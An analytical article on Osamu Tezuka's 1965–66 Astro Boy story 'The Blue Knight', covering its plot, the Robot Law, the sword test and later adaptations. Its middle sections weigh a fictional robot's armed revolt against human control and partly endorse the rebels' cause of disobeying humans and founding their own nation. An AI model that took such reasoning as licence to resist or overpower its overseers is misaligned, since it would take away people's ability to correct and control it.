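# "The Blue Knight": Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy story of a robot uprising for robot rights

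## What happens in "The Blue Knight"?

"The Blue Knight" (*Ao Kishi*) is a story from *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's manga about a robot boy who lives among humans in the early twenty-first century. It ran in the magazine *Shōnen* from October 1965 to March 1966. A robot in blue armour starts an armed revolt against the laws that make robots serve humans, and Astro Boy must choose a side. He changes his mind twice and dies as a result of the second change.

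Tezuka (1928–1989) qualified as a physician but made his career in comics and animation. His robot boy first appeared in 1951 as a side character in a serial called *Ambassador Atom*. The magazine's editor then asked for a series about him, on the condition that he have human feelings and be someone readers could feel close to. That series ran in *Shōnen*, a monthly boys' magazine, from April 1952 to March 1968. The hero is named Atom in Japanese and Astro Boy, or Astro, in English editions.

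Atom's maker is Dr. Tenma, head of Japan's Ministry of Science, who builds him to replace a son killed in a road accident. The robot looks exactly like the boy but never grows, and Tenma, frustrated, sells him to a circus. Professor Ochanomizu, Tenma's successor at the Ministry, campaigns successfully for robots to have legal rights, which frees Atom. He becomes Atom's guardian and builds him a robot family: a mother and father, a sister called Uran and a brother called Cobalt. Atom goes to an ordinary school with human children. He can also fly and has the strength of 100,000 horses, so governments and criminals often seek him out.

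Frederik L. Schodt translated the story into English for Dark Horse Comics' *Astro Boy Volume 19 TPB*, published in 2003. Penguin Random House (2020) lists an e-book of the same volume at 208 pages. The book contains one other story, the direct sequel "Astro Boy Reborn".

### The Robot Law

Robots in Atom's world live under a code of ten laws. Krebs (2006), in *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*, names three of them, citing Schodt: a robot must not harm a human, must not leave the country without permission, and must not change the gender its makers gave it. TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of fiction, lists all ten. In paraphrase, they require a robot to:

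1. serve humanity;
2. never kill or injure a human;
3. call the human who made it "father";
4. make anything it likes except money;
5. stay in the country unless it has permission to leave;
6. keep the gender it started with;
7. keep its own face, and not turn itself into a different robot;
8. never become a child, if its maker built it as an adult;
9. never put back together a robot that a human has taken apart;
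10. leave human homes and tools undamaged.

The list of laws comes from a fan wiki, which is an unreliable source, but it largely agrees with scholarship where the two overlap. Robertson (2016), in *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, gives the sixth and seventh laws the same numbers and much the same meaning, except that her wording allows a robot to change its appearance or identity if it has permission. The first law is less certain, since TV Tropes also quotes a version in which robots exist to make people happy.

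This code, with its rule about whom to call "father", is more domestic than the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's American science fiction of the same era. Robertson calls Asimov's laws universal and abstract, and contrasts them with Tezuka's concern for robots and humans living together in a conventional family setting. Atom, at least, is physically able to break Tezuka's laws. Krebs describes an earlier adventure in which he slips out of the country illegally to save Ochanomizu from a criminal.

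None of the ten laws puts a duty on humans. Robot rights, meaning protections owed to robots for their own sake, do exist in this world, since they freed Atom from the circus. But humans still put robots to work in mines and send old ones to reprocessing factories to be scrapped. The reviewer at The Slings and Arrows, in *Astro Boy Volume 19*, reads the laws as protecting humans while making slaves of robots, with no freedom of thought or movement. Krebs cites two more optimistic episodes, one in which a robot becomes president and another in which robots win a day off work. Tezuka evidently did not keep robots' legal status consistent over sixteen years of monthly instalments, and in "The Blue Knight" he focuses on what the laws take away from robots.

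### The raids, the punch and the offer

Astro Boy Online, a website about the series, retells the plot at length, and Astro Boy Wiki fills in several scenes. The story is about a rebel who rides a flying robot horse, carries a lance and attacks the places where robots suffer most, including the mines and the reprocessing factories. When he ran away, his creator, Dr. Los, begged him not to hurt any humans, but he ignores this. His raids kill people, including cruel overseers, and he feels no remorse. He also destroys robots who stand in his way, because he thinks they are fools for defending humans who treat them as slaves.

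Meanwhile Atom's class has a new pupil, a robot boy called Tonto. A human classmate, Shibugaki, teases him, hits him, and dares him to hit back, knowing that the Robot Law forbids it, and Tonto does. Regular readers would have found this odd. As 岩本 (Iwamoto) observes in *ロボットの表象* ("Representations of Robots"), Atom usually puts up with Shibugaki's bullying and does not use force. Without appealing to obedience, Atom tries to explain to Tonto that a robot's punch could have killed the boy, however nasty he had been, but Tonto does not care.

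The adults take the matter seriously, and Ochanomizu drives to Tonto's home with Atom's teacher, called Mustachio in the English edition. On the way, he brings up Atlas, the first robot on record to have hurt humans deliberately. At the house they meet Maria, a beautiful young woman acting as Tonto's guardian. According to Astro Boy Wiki, the visit ends abruptly when Mustachio stumbles on the Blue Knight's horse, switched off, in the basement.

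One night the Knight comes to Atom's house and proposes that they join forces to found a kingdom where robots need not obey humans. Atom refuses, which is the first of three decisions on which any reading of the story depends. He says he cannot allow innocent humans to be killed, but in Astro Boy Online's retelling he neither defends the Robot Law nor objects to a robot state as such. The two fight, and the Knight escapes with a cracked helmet.

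### Count Burg and the sword test

The crack reveals the Knight's identity. In the south of France he destroys the White Knight, a robot built by the French Ministry of Science to stop him, but he loses his helmet in the fight and flies away bareheaded. Atom, who has been chasing him, dives into the sea, catches him putting on a new helmet, and sees Tonto's face. The Knight denies being Tonto, and they fight again on the ocean floor until a submarine approaches and the Knight leaves so quickly that he forgets his sword.

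The divers who come out of the submarine include a nobleman, Count Burg, who says he has been looking for a fight with the Knight. Atom touches the abandoned sword and gets a shock. Burg takes it to the Ministry of Science and finds that it shocks some robots while others can hold it without trouble. He tells the scientists and police that only robots of the Knight's kind can hold the sword, and that they must therefore be as dangerous as the Knight. Inspector Tawashi, who tends to suspect robots whenever there is a crime, agrees to have the sword copied so that the police can test every robot and send those that can hold it to the scrapyard.

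Being able to hold the sword is terrible evidence that a robot is dangerous. Burg infers that any other robot who can hold it is a threat because the Knight can. Nobody asks what each robot has done. Ochanomizu protests, but the others overrule him. The police drag away robots who plead their innocence. The Slings and Arrows puts their number in the thousands and calls the places that hold them concentration camps.

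Then the police come to Atom's house. The sword shocks Atom, Uran and Cobalt, so the police clear them. It does not shock their parents, so the police condemn both. Tezuka makes the test fail in both directions. The parents are home-loving robots built by Ochanomizu, and they have a different maker from the Knight. The three children soon go to war with the army, and two of them kidnap its commander.

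The family turns to Ochanomizu for help but is told that he has been away on a trip for three days and nobody knows where he went. In fact, Burg has tied him up and gagged him in the Ministry's basement. With no one left to protect the family legally, Atom takes his parents from the police by force, and the whole family flees to the mountains of Japan, where hundreds of other fugitives have gathered around the Knight.

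Atom's second decision is to join the revolt. He still does not want to hurt humans needlessly, but after what they have done to his parents and the others, he now supports building the independent robot nation that the Knight has wanted from the start. The Knight welcomes him and takes off his helmet. Atom is astonished to see that the face underneath no longer looks anything like Tonto's.

### The battle in the mountains

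Burg gets a tip about the camp and attacks it with tanks and missiles. The robots hold off the first assault, but then a huge electromagnetic pulse paralyses them, and missiles fall around them. Cobalt and Uran save the camp by tunnelling to Burg, seizing him and dragging him back through the tunnel. They force him to order his men to turn off the pulse, but he also orders them to keep fighting as hard as they can.

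A battle of endurance follows. When Atom and the other fighters run low on energy, the civilians in the camp give up their own to keep them going. A giant flying battleship rescues Burg, but the Knight still defeats the army and captures Burg again.

After the rebels win, the Knight announces that he will execute all the human soldiers. Atom's third decision is to break with him. He protests, and when that fails, he fights the leader he has just helped to win. His objection is close to the one he made on the night of the offer. He was willing to fight soldiers who were firing missiles at his family, but he will not let the Knight kill them as prisoners.

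Atom, who has broken with the revolt over a mass execution, is still fighting the Knight when Dr. Los arrives with Ochanomizu, whom he has freed from the basement. Los, the father whom the Knight has disowned, starts to explain where the Knight came from. The Knight throws his spear to silence Los, but Atom puts himself in its path to protect Los and is destroyed.

Ochanomizu turns on the Knight. You may hate humans, he tells him in effect, but some robots are ready to give their lives for them, and one has just done it. The Knight is humbled, and lets Los tell the story. (Astro Boy Wiki's page on the Knight has Ochanomizu "rebuild" him at this point, almost certainly a slip for "rebuke".)

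### Maria, Tonto and Blue Bon

Los had first built a handsome adult robot called Blue Bon, then a younger sister, Maria, and a little brother, Tonto. He loved all three as his own children. They lived in Austria, where Maria studied music. At first, Tezuka treats her beauty as a joke. In the passage that Astro Boy Wiki quotes from the English edition, Los recalls that "even the robot planes flying overhead sometimes crashed at the sight of her".

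Count Burg came to the house and asked to marry Maria. No human had ever married a robot. She was delighted, and Los and Blue Bon consented. But Burg turned out to loathe robots. On his estate he whipped his robot servants and called them vermin, though he told Maria that she was different. When she kept objecting, he began to abuse her too, and when he caught her telephoning Los for help, he beat her with an electric whip. Tonto took a flying car to rescue her. Burg caught them, smashed them to pieces and left the remains at Los's house. Mad with grief, Blue Bon destroyed the Count's castle, and Burg vowed to confront him.

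This changes how the earlier chapters read. The man who persuaded the police that robots are dangerous had murdered two robots and was in a private feud with a third over property.

Brophy (2003), in *Robots, Cyborgs & Androids in the Manga of Osamu Tezuka*, a set of notes for a slide lecture, calls Maria the Knight's wife and Tonto his son. This is hard to reconcile with the plot, in which Burg marries Maria with Blue Bon's blessing, and in both of the fuller retellings the three are siblings. The spelling of the names also varies. Los is spelled "Ross" in Brophy and on the wiki's page about Maria, probably because Japanese script does not distinguish *l* from *r*, and Brophy spells Burg as "Brug".

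Ochanomizu now understands why the Knight hates humans, but he wonders whom he met at Tonto's house and who hit Shibugaki, if Burg destroyed Maria and Tonto years ago. Los explains that he could not bear to throw the two bodies away. Without telling Blue Bon, Los altered him so that he could turn into either Tonto or Maria. When Blue Bon found out, he felt like a freak and came to hate his own maker as well. Los built him the armour and helmet to hide his body, and Blue Bon left to destroy the Robot Law and found a nation where robots could be free.

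The retellings differ on what Los did. In Astro Boy Online's version, Blue Bon has gained the power to change shape, so the schoolboy and the young woman may be only forms he takes. In Astro Boy Wiki's version, Los put the siblings' processors as well as their faces into their brother's body. Maria and Tonto are alive inside it, the three take turns controlling it, and Blue Bon lets the other two out to live as civilians. Brophy, who describes the Knight as containing both of them, seems to agree with the wiki. If the wiki is right, the real Tonto threw the punch, and killing the Knight would kill all three siblings.

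Either way, the Knight's body violates the Robot Law. It changes gender, which the sixth law forbids, and face, which the seventh forbids, and it turns an adult into a child, which the eighth forbids. Los committed no offence by making it. Even the ninth law, which forbids reassembling a robot that a human has taken apart, applies only when another robot does the work. Whether Tezuka planned this is a guess, but the laws closely fit the story, in which Blue Bon became an outlaw because a human operated on him without asking.

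The Knight takes off his armour to show the others how he changes. He apologises for what he did to Atom and says he hopes that Ochanomizu and Los can repair him. Burg, still a prisoner, sees that the armour is off. He breaks away from his guards, grabs the Knight's spear and drives it through his back, and the Knight explodes. Astro Boy Online's retelling mentions no robot nation after that, and no change to the Robot Law.

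Tezuka follows the killing with slapstick. Ochanomizu, who has urged restraint until now, punches the cackling Count in the stomach and face, then uses his enormous nose to hammer him into the ground. Atom's family grieves over his wrecked body, and Ochanomizu promises to do everything he can to repair it. "Astro Boy Reborn" begins from this point.

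## Does the story side with the revolt?

For most of its length, yes. Tezuka gives the rebels real grievances, makes the authorities cruel and stupid, and sends his hero over to the rebel side. Atom turns against the Knight only when the Knight has won and wants to kill his prisoners. The Knight never sets out a formal argument, but what he says and does amounts to this:

1. Robots think and feel.
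2. The law gives them duties and no effective protection.
3. Humans will not change the law.
4. Robots may therefore use force to free themselves and found a nation of their own.

### Do the robots have a grievance?

The story gives almost no reason to doubt that robots think and feel. Maria is delighted when Burg proposes, her brother goes mad with grief when she dies, and condemned robots plead for their lives. Even the humans who mistreat robots act as if they believe robots have feelings. Shibugaki's teasing, for example, would be pointless if robots could not mind it.

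Other parts of the series leave more room for doubt. The manga critic Natsume (2022), in *The Mystery Behind Astro Boy*, recalls a 1958 episode in which a villain's gun blows open Atom's chest and the lively boy freezes like a wooden doll. As a child, Natsume found it painful that Atom could become a mere automaton in an instant. In "The Blue Knight", the army's electromagnetic pulse similarly disables a whole camp of robots. But this doesn't show that the robots had no feelings beforehand, since a general anaesthetic can also make a human unresponsive.

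The complaint about the law depends on the word "effective", because robots do have some rights. The historian Ada Palmer goes much further in Fix The News' *The Long History of AI*, a 2026 interview, saying that the robot laws in *Astro Boy* are a Civil Rights Act that gives robots citizenship and the vote. That may fit the episode about a robot president, but it is hard to reconcile with the ten laws, none of which grants a robot anything. In this story, whatever rights robots have don't help them when they need them. Even after smashing two robots to pieces, Burg can walk into the Ministry of Science and advise the police on which robots to scrap.

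It is much less clear that humans will never change the law. Ochanomizu has already changed it once, by campaigning. A peaceful solution fails in this story partly because Burg ties him up in a basement, and if he had been free, Atom's parents might have had a legal way out. But his colleagues had overruled him about the sword before he disappeared. The Knight was raiding mines long before the police tested anyone, and Astro Boy Online does not mention him trying persuasion.

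Whether robots may use force depends on whom they use it against. A raid on a reprocessing factory stops humans from destroying robots. If robots feel, the raid is defence of others, and most people who accept any violence would accept some for that purpose. The Knight's killing of robots who stand in his way is harder to justify, because he wants robots to be free to disobey humans but destroys those who choose to protect humans. He could reply that slaves who defend their masters have not really chosen to. That reply does not work for Atom, who first refuses to join him and later does, on his own judgement both times.

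The Knight's war also makes robots less safe. The Slings and Arrows traces the round-up to his attacks. The police are to blame for their bad reasoning, but without the Knight they would have had no sword to copy.

The demand for a separate nation is easier to defend. The Robot Law forbids robots to leave the country without permission, so a robot who only wants to be left alone cannot legally choose to move away.

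### The sword test in numbers

Burg's suspicion had some basis. According to Astro Boy Online, the violent robot Atlas had a device called the Omega Factor built into him. A robot's construction can therefore be related to its violence in Atom's world, and a test for a dangerous part might make sense. But Burg never shows that the sword detects such a part.

Suppose a city has 1,000 robots and one is a rebel. The police make them all try the sword, and the rebel and 299 others can hold it.

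| | Can hold the sword (condemned) | Gets a shock (cleared) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent | 299 | 700 | 999 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If a robot can hold the sword, the chance that it is the rebel rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300. That would be mildly useful if the police only wanted to know whom to question first. Instead they send all 300 robots to the scrapyard, and 299 of them have done nothing. A condemned robot would be as likely to be guilty as innocent only if 150 of the 300 were rebels.

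The numbers are also generous to Burg, because they assume that the sword never clears a guilty robot.

The test then turns innocent robots into the rebels it was supposed to find. A robot that faces the scrapyard for holding a sword gains nothing by behaving well, and only the rebels offer it shelter. If 100 of the 299 innocent robots escape to the mountains and take up arms, the Knight has 100 followers, and about a third of the robots who can hold the sword are at war with humans. Burg could then cite that figure as proof that he had been right.

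Even the robots the police clear have reasons to rebel. Atom is probably the robot in Japan that the government has most reason not to provoke. The police clear him, Uran and Cobalt but condemn their parents, which drives all three to join the Knight.

### What Atom accepts and what he refuses

Atom comes to accept the robot nation, but he does not accept the killing of innocent people or prisoners in any of his three decisions. When he breaks with the Knight, he does not return to the side of the police. In Astro Boy Online's retelling, he objects to the executions but not to the nation.

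These views are largely compatible. Ethicists of war usually judge the reasons for fighting separately from how the war is fought, and an army with a just cause still has no right to shoot captives. Atom is more open to criticism for trusting the Knight at all, since he knew the Knight had killed humans without remorse and still helped him win. But Atom's parents were facing the scrapyard and Ochanomizu was missing, so it is hard to say where else he should have taken them.

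Ochanomizu's rebuke, that some robots will give their lives for humans, is a good answer to the Knight's hatred. The Knight thinks robots who protect humans are fools, but he can hardly dismiss Atom as a willing slave, because Atom has just fought a human army beside him.

The rebuke does not answer the complaint about the law. Atom's sacrifice has no bearing on whether humans may work robots in mines or scrap them for holding a sword. If anything, it makes the law look worse, since the police were ready to destroy the parents of a robot who would die for a human. Using the sacrifice to defend robots is also uncomfortable, because the Robot Law already orders them to serve humanity, and a robot who would rather not die for anyone does not deserve to be scrapped either. The Knight apologises for what he did to Atom, but Astro Boy Online does not report him taking back anything he said about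 the law.

### Is it only revenge?

Another objection, based on the flashback, is that the Knight never had a political cause and has been taking revenge on the human race because Burg killed his brother and sister. Brophy files the story under "Robot family trauma", and his short notes on it cover only the flashback.

But the mines, the scrapyards and the round-ups are unjust to robots who have never heard of Maria, and would be equally unjust if the Knight had no family and wanted only power. Burg's crime is not purely private, either. He was whipping his robot servants before he turned on his wife, and after killing two robots he kept his freedom and his influence. The police even asked for his views on swords, which they presumably would have been less likely to do if he had killed two humans.

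One drawback of the flashback is that it makes one man, Burg, responsible for so much. He proposes the test, kidnaps Ochanomizu, commands the army and finally kills the Knight. Inspector Tawashi, who agreed to the test, and the officials who overruled Ochanomizu have no part in the ending as Astro Boy Online retells it. A reader commenting on the critic Bill Benzon's essay *The Robot as Subaltern* (New Savanna, 2023) asks whose side Atom is on in the series as a whole, if he keeps going after "bad" robots and cannot fight the worse people behind them. In "The Blue Knight" he does fight such people for a while, but a human gives Burg his beating, no court tries Burg, and the Robot Law remains in force.

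### "Astro Boy Reborn"

Little has changed in the sequel, "Astro Boy Reborn", which ran from March to May 1966. According to Astro Boy Wiki's *Astro Boy Reborn*, Ochanomizu needs Dr. Tenma, Atom's original maker, to repair Atom. The Ministry broadcasts an appeal to Tenma, who agrees to a secret late-night meeting at an airport. He demands ownership of Atom in return. Ochanomizu refuses and spends a month trying to repair Atom without Tenma. After twenty-three failures he gives in and calls Tenma, who now also wants Atom's robot family scrapped. Ochanomizu tries once more and fails. In tears, Atom's parents volunteer to go to the scrapyard if it will save Atom.

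Within months, the parents Atom went to war to protect face the scrapyard again. According to Astro Boy Online, Tenma argues that the Ministry built them without his permission.

Tenma takes Atom to a secret laboratory full of huge robots and announces that his son will conquer the world. He modifies Atom and brings him back to life, but does not get the obedient son he wanted. Atom declares the laboratory a place for robots only, drags both men outside and breaks the Robot Law by refusing to call Tenma his father. Ochanomizu tells him that he has a real family, locked in the Ministry's warehouse. Atom, who can tell when humans are lying, knows this is true. He wakes the biggest of Tenma's robots and sets off to break his family out, while Tenma laughs in triumph. The volume ends there, and the story continues in the next.

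The rebuilt Atom takes a position close to the Knight's original one. He wants a place without humans, and he is ready to use force to free captive robots. He has a good reason, since the Ministry has locked up his family. But in "The Blue Knight", Atom joined the revolt with his mind unaltered, because of what he had seen the police do. In the sequel, he is angry after an engineer who dreams of conquest has altered him, and Ochanomizu vows to restore him to normal. A reader could easily conclude that rebellion in a robot is a fault to repair.

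In his introduction to the two stories, which The Slings and Arrows summarises, Tezuka recalled that in 1965 he came under pressure to make his cheerful hero darker and angrier, to match the mood of the times. He reluctantly changed Atom in the sequel, "Astro Boy Reborn", and found that readers disliked the change as much as he did. The review mentions the change only in connection with the sequel, but the same pressure may also have influenced "The Blue Knight", which began that October and has Atom fighting an army. Readers who disliked an altered Atom may still have sympathised with the robots' cause.

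### Tezuka's war and the occupation

In 1967, the year after both stories ended, Tezuka explained in the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* that the series was about the deep misunderstanding that might arise between humans and robots, and that he had never meant to celebrate a glorious scientific future. He drew on a humiliation from the end of the war, when a group of American soldiers beat him because he could not communicate with them in English. Benzon quotes this account of the article from Schodt's 2007 book *The Astro Boy Essays*.

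"Misunderstanding" is a mild word for what happens in "The Blue Knight". The sword test is a misunderstanding about who is dangerous, but Burg knows what he is doing when he whips Maria for telephoning her father.

Benzon draws on the beating to propose a larger theory, that the robots stand for the Japanese under American occupation and the humans for the occupiers. The dates fit, since the occupation ended in April 1952, the month Atom's own series began. Atom's position also fits, since he is the most powerful character in the series yet cheerfully obeys Ochanomizu and his teacher. Benzon presents the theory as one part of an explanation for the series' popularity. He also sees a weakness in it, because robots did nothing to deserve their low status, whereas Japan had fought and lost a war. The reader who asked whose side Atom is on adds that Japan was itself an empire with subject peoples.

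Benzon does not discuss "The Blue Knight", and his theory fits it only in part. It is easy to connect a boy who must not hit back, whatever his tormentor does, with a young man beaten by foreign soldiers. But Tezuka began the story thirteen years after the occupation ended. Benzon also says that robots in the series serve humans by nature and cannot harm them, while "The Blue Knight" depends on robots being able to harm humans. Tonto can hit Shibugaki, and the Knight can kill. Only the law forbids it, which is why the Knight thinks the law is worth destroying.

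Other scholars give more weight to science and to earlier fiction. Ito (2010), in *Vor Astro Boy* ("Before Astro Boy"), traces the robot who thinks and makes moral judgements to postwar Japan's high hopes for science, above all for atomic energy. Ito also describes a 1939 novel by Unno Jūza in which the robot is a tool in enemy hands with no personality of its own. Such a robot could go out of control without having a grievance. Milthorpe (2025), in *Tezuka's literary robot*, argues that Tezuka reworked Unno's ideas through the humanism of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* These accounts are compatible with Benzon's, since they help explain how readers could believe in a robot with a mind, and he offers a reason why they might have taken its side.

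Tezuka's remarks about prejudice are gradualist. *Message for Earth*, a page on his official website, quotes him as saying that discrimination is extremely hard to wipe out and that perhaps people can only try one step at a time. The page applies this to Atom, who fights for humans and still hears them say, "We should have known that we couldn't trust a robot." Burg and Tawashi reason the same way. Tezuka's remark is closer to Ochanomizu's politics than to the Knight's, though it is not about "The Blue Knight".

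The American civil rights movement appears elsewhere in the series. In Uncanny Magazine's *Censorship and Genre Fiction*, Palmer describes Atom meeting American civil rights activists and helping robots campaign for equal rights. She argues that Tezuka could write about racism this way because censors paid little attention to science fiction. In her essay for Strange Horizons, she adds that Atom fights anti-robot groups who wear Ku Klux Klan robes. She does not connect any of this to the Knight, and The Slings and Arrows mentions the mood of 1965 without naming a particular protest.

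Tezuka's own record on race was also mixed. Covert's *The Tezuka Controversy* describes a campaign against his drawings of Black people, which protesters condemned as degrading stereotypes. The anthropologist John G. Russell told Covert that Tezuka had known of the objections since 1965, the year he began "The Blue Knight". NBC executives reportedly persuaded him to alter the characters for American viewers, but he left them unchanged in Japan.

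## How does it compare with other robot revolts, and how have later versions changed it?

Robots have rebelled in fiction since Čapek introduced the word "robot" in *R.U.R.*, a Czech play that premiered in 1921. In the play, robots kill almost all of humanity. It reached Tokyo in 1924, and Tezuka read it in 1938, when he was about ten, according to Benzon's essay published on New Savanna.

The title *R.U.R.* stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that sells artificial workers. The workers are flesh and blood, not metal, and they look human. Helena Glory, who wants better treatment for them, persuades one of the company's scientists to make some of them more like people. The robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

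Tezuka kept Čapek's basic situation, in which humans make robots to do their work and the robots come to hate them for it, but he gave the revolt a different aim. Čapek's rebels issue a manifesto telling robots to kill all humans, protect the factories, railways and mines, and then get back to work. The Blue Knight raids the mines and wants a separate nation for robots.

Čapek's robots had named leaders before Tezuka's did. Radius tells Helena that he wants no master and would like to be master over others. The Czech text also has a robot called Damon, whom Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, considers central to the play's philosophical themes, but Paul Selver cut him from the English translation that American audiences saw. Neither leader has suffered a personal loss like Blue Bon's loss of Maria. Radius despises humans in general, because they give orders while robots do everything,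 whereas Blue Bon had a family and can name the man who destroyed it.

Tezuka's story is largely about what a decent robot should do when a revolt begins. Čapek never has to address this in *R.U.R.*, because the play has no counterpart to Atom and none of its robots takes the humans' side.

The rebels in Čapek's *R.U.R.* win, then discover that they can't make more robots because Helena has burned the formula. Near the end, Alquist proposes to dissect one of two young robots, and each begs to die in the other's place. He concludes that they are in love and sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Both writers treat a robot's willingness to die for somebody else as decisive. In Čapek's play it shows that robots are fit to inherit the world, while in "The Blue Knight" Atom dies for a human and Ochanomizu uses his death to reproach the rebels.

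Sun Minqiao (孫旻喬, 2021), in a doctoral thesis on robots in modern Japanese popular culture, argues that Western writers tend to treat robots either as enemies, as in *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*, or as obedient tools, as in Asimov's stories. The Knight fits neither category, because he is a danger to humans but Tezuka spends much of the story showing why he is angry. A closer Western parallel is *Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 French video game in which androids rise up and the player decides whether their leader uses protest or violence.

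### Tezuka's earlier rebels

Tezuka had been drawing robot revolts for twenty years before "The Blue Knight". Around 1945, when the wartime authorities had put him to work in a munitions factory, he drew an unpublished comic called *Yūrei Otoko* ("Ghost Man"). Its character Pupo is one of 500 robots whose owner works them until they break. Pupo asks for someone to smash all 500 at once, which they would prefer. The robots riot, and their owner melts Pupo in a furnace.

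Sun sees the influence of *R.U.R.* in the riot and a portrait of Tezuka in Pupo, since Tezuka had been through forced labour and near-starvation. Tezuka was already drawing enslaved robots when the people ordering him about were Japanese, which weakens Benzon's theory about the American occupation, at least as an account of where the idea came from.

*Metropolis* (1949) is closer to the Knight's story. Its hero, Michi, is an artificial child who can be male or female and longs to find its parents. A villain, Duke Red, reveals that it has none. Michi then leads the robots from Red's factory against humanity, and dies when its artificial cells fail. In 1965, Tezuka reused the loss of a family, the body that can change sex, and the rebel who turns on humans after learning what one of them made him into.

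Sun thinks Tezuka broke with these doomed robots when he created Atom in 1951. Atom has a will of his own, but he uses it to do what humans need. If Sun is right, "The Blue Knight" sets a robot of the older kind against Atom, who changes sides for a while.

In "Atlas" (1956), the character with the grievance is a human, Dr. Ram. According to Astro Boy Wiki, he is a Black Latin American scientist who wants revenge on the white and Asian people who treated his people as slaves. His mother's masters beat her to death. He builds the robot Atlas with an Omega Factor, which makes Atlas violent, and Atlas tries to send lava into a shelter full of poor villagers. Ram then captures Atom and makes him choose between receiving an Omega Factor and being destroyed. Before Ram can shoot, Atlas returns from robbing a bank, says he has had enough of being treated like a slave, and fatally injures Ram.

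Ram has done to Atlas what others did to Ram's people, but nobody in the story takes up Atlas's complaint. Atlas attacks Atom next, and Atom throws him into an electromagnetic barrier that turns him to dust. Nine years later, in "The Blue Knight," Tezuka made the grievance the rebel robot's own and had Atom partly agree with it.

Elsewhere in the series, robots win their rights through politics. In "His Highness Dead Cross", a country elects a robot president and a group of humans tries to seize power illegally. In "Mad Machine", a robot politician demands a day off for robots, called Machine Day, and human opponents threaten to cause chaos in the country. Krebs reports that both stories end with the robots getting their rights and humans recognising them as equals.

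In these two stories, the humans turn to force. The robots don't need to, because they already hold public office. The Knight's followers hold no office, and the police are coming to scrap them. Tezuka could support both the president and, up to a point, the rebels without contradicting himself.

A third approach appears in "Robot Land", which Benzon describes on New Savanna. Robot slaves beneath a theme park make weapons for its owner, and Atom, Ochanomizu, Mustachio and Atom's human classmates help free them. Humans and robots can easily work together here because the culprit is one criminal, whereas in "The Blue Knight" the police and the army are enforcing the law.

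### The later versions

Later writers and directors have changed what the rebel wants, how he treats humans and, above all, what Atom does.

| Version | What the rebel wants | What he does to humans | What Atom does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manga, 1965–66 | A robot nation and an end to the Robot Law | Kills them without remorse | Refuses him, joins him, then breaks with him | Atom and the Knight both die, and the law stays |
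| Television, 1966 | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same, but loses only an arm | Burg kills the Knight, then falls to his death |
| Short film, 1999 | To fight the humans who broke up his family | Attacks soldiers, then saves civilians | Tries to talk him round and fights him | The Knight dies holding up a building |
| Television, 2003–04 | Safety for robots, then a state | Attacks them, but sometimes helps to save them | Mediates | The rebels leave Earth |
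| *Pluto*, 2003–09 | No nation or change in the law | Has killed one | Asks his advice, later helps him escape | He dies destroying the machine behind the murders |

The rebels get their freedom only in the 2003 series, and they have to leave the planet to get it. Atom fights in the rebel army only in the manga and, presumably, in the 1966 episodes, which Astro Boy Wiki describes as basically the same story.

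Those episodes, numbers 179 and 180 of the first television series, aired on 27 August and 3 September 1966, five months after the manga finished. They give more time to Burg's first meeting with Maria's family, so the marriage is certainly still in the story. Burg still kills the Knight, but then the cliff he is standing on crumbles, whereas in the manga, according to Astro Boy Wiki, the authorities detain him. The television ending punishes Burg more harshly, but the authorities no longer have to deal with a man whose advice they had taken.

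The American run of the series ended in August 1965, two months before Tezuka began the story. That is a simpler explanation for why the episodes never came out in English than the mature themes the wiki cites.

The Knight does not appear in the 1980 colour series, where Atlas takes over much of his role. Burg becomes Count Walpur Guiss, a roboticist who has rejected humans and wants a new breed of robot to overtake them. He demolishes his robot maid, Livian, for accidentally breaking a statue, and tries to steal her back after Atlas rebuilds her. Livian takes Maria's place, but she is a servant rather than a wife, and her attacker is supposedly on the robots' side.

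The remaining versions came after Tezuka's death. His company made the 1999 film, which lasts about eleven minutes, for a theatre in Kyoto's station building. It shared a double bill with a film about the Shinsengumi, a police force that raided a rebel meeting at a Kyoto inn in 1864. The Phoenix, another Tezuka character, narrates both films and asks why humans use war to solve their problems. According to Tezuka Productions, the Knight regards humans as enemies because they dominate robots and other creatures, while Atom rejects war because he believes humans will someday see their mistakes.

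According to Astro Boy Online's *Tetsuwan Atomu*, Atom asks the Knight to give up his hatred, and the Knight concludes that anyone who disagrees with him is an enemy. General Lamp and his airborne troops attack them both. One of the aircraft crashes into the building they are standing on, and Atom is too weak to hold it up. The Knight, remembering his family, takes Atom's place and dies in the explosion. Atom and Ochanomizu watch the sunset, still sure that humans and robots will understand each other one day.

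In the manga, Atom dies protecting a human from the Knight, but in the film the Knight dies protecting humans. This makes the Knight easier to like, but little remains of his argument for revolt. Maria and Tonto appear in flashback, but neither account of the film mentions a marriage, a sword test or the Robot Law. Atom's parents are not rounded up, so he has no reason to join the rebels and never does.

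Anime News Network's *Astro Boy* page credits Satoshi Kuwabara with writing and directing the film. He also directed the episode that introduces the Knight in the 2003 series, which had far more time to develop the character. In the series, the Knight starts as a repair robot at an arena where robots fight for human spectators. After seeing the robots he repaired smashed again in the next fight, he tries to free them, and his owner throws him into space. Astro Boy Wiki gives his real name as Cobalt and his owner's as Grudon. They are Blue Bon and Hamegg in the Japanese version, so the wiki may be following the English dub.

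The 2003 series has no human husband or sword, but a mistaken accusation works well in place of the sword test. A girl called Ena falls downstairs, and a butler wrongly reports that Kipp, a robot she loves, pushed her. The authorities decide to dismantle every robot of Kipp's model, the GP IV. Like Burg, they condemn a whole class of robots for what one supposedly did, but in this version that robot is innocent. The Knight rescues the GP IVs and founds a state called Robotania in Antarctica.

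According to Astro Boy Wiki, Robotania then declared war on humans. In the episode synopses, however, humans start the conflict. They mistake the founding of the state for a rebellion, decide to dismantle every robot with artificial intelligence, and send a force to Antarctica. In its summary of the series, Tezuka Productions also blames the persecution of robots on conspiracies by anti-robot factions.

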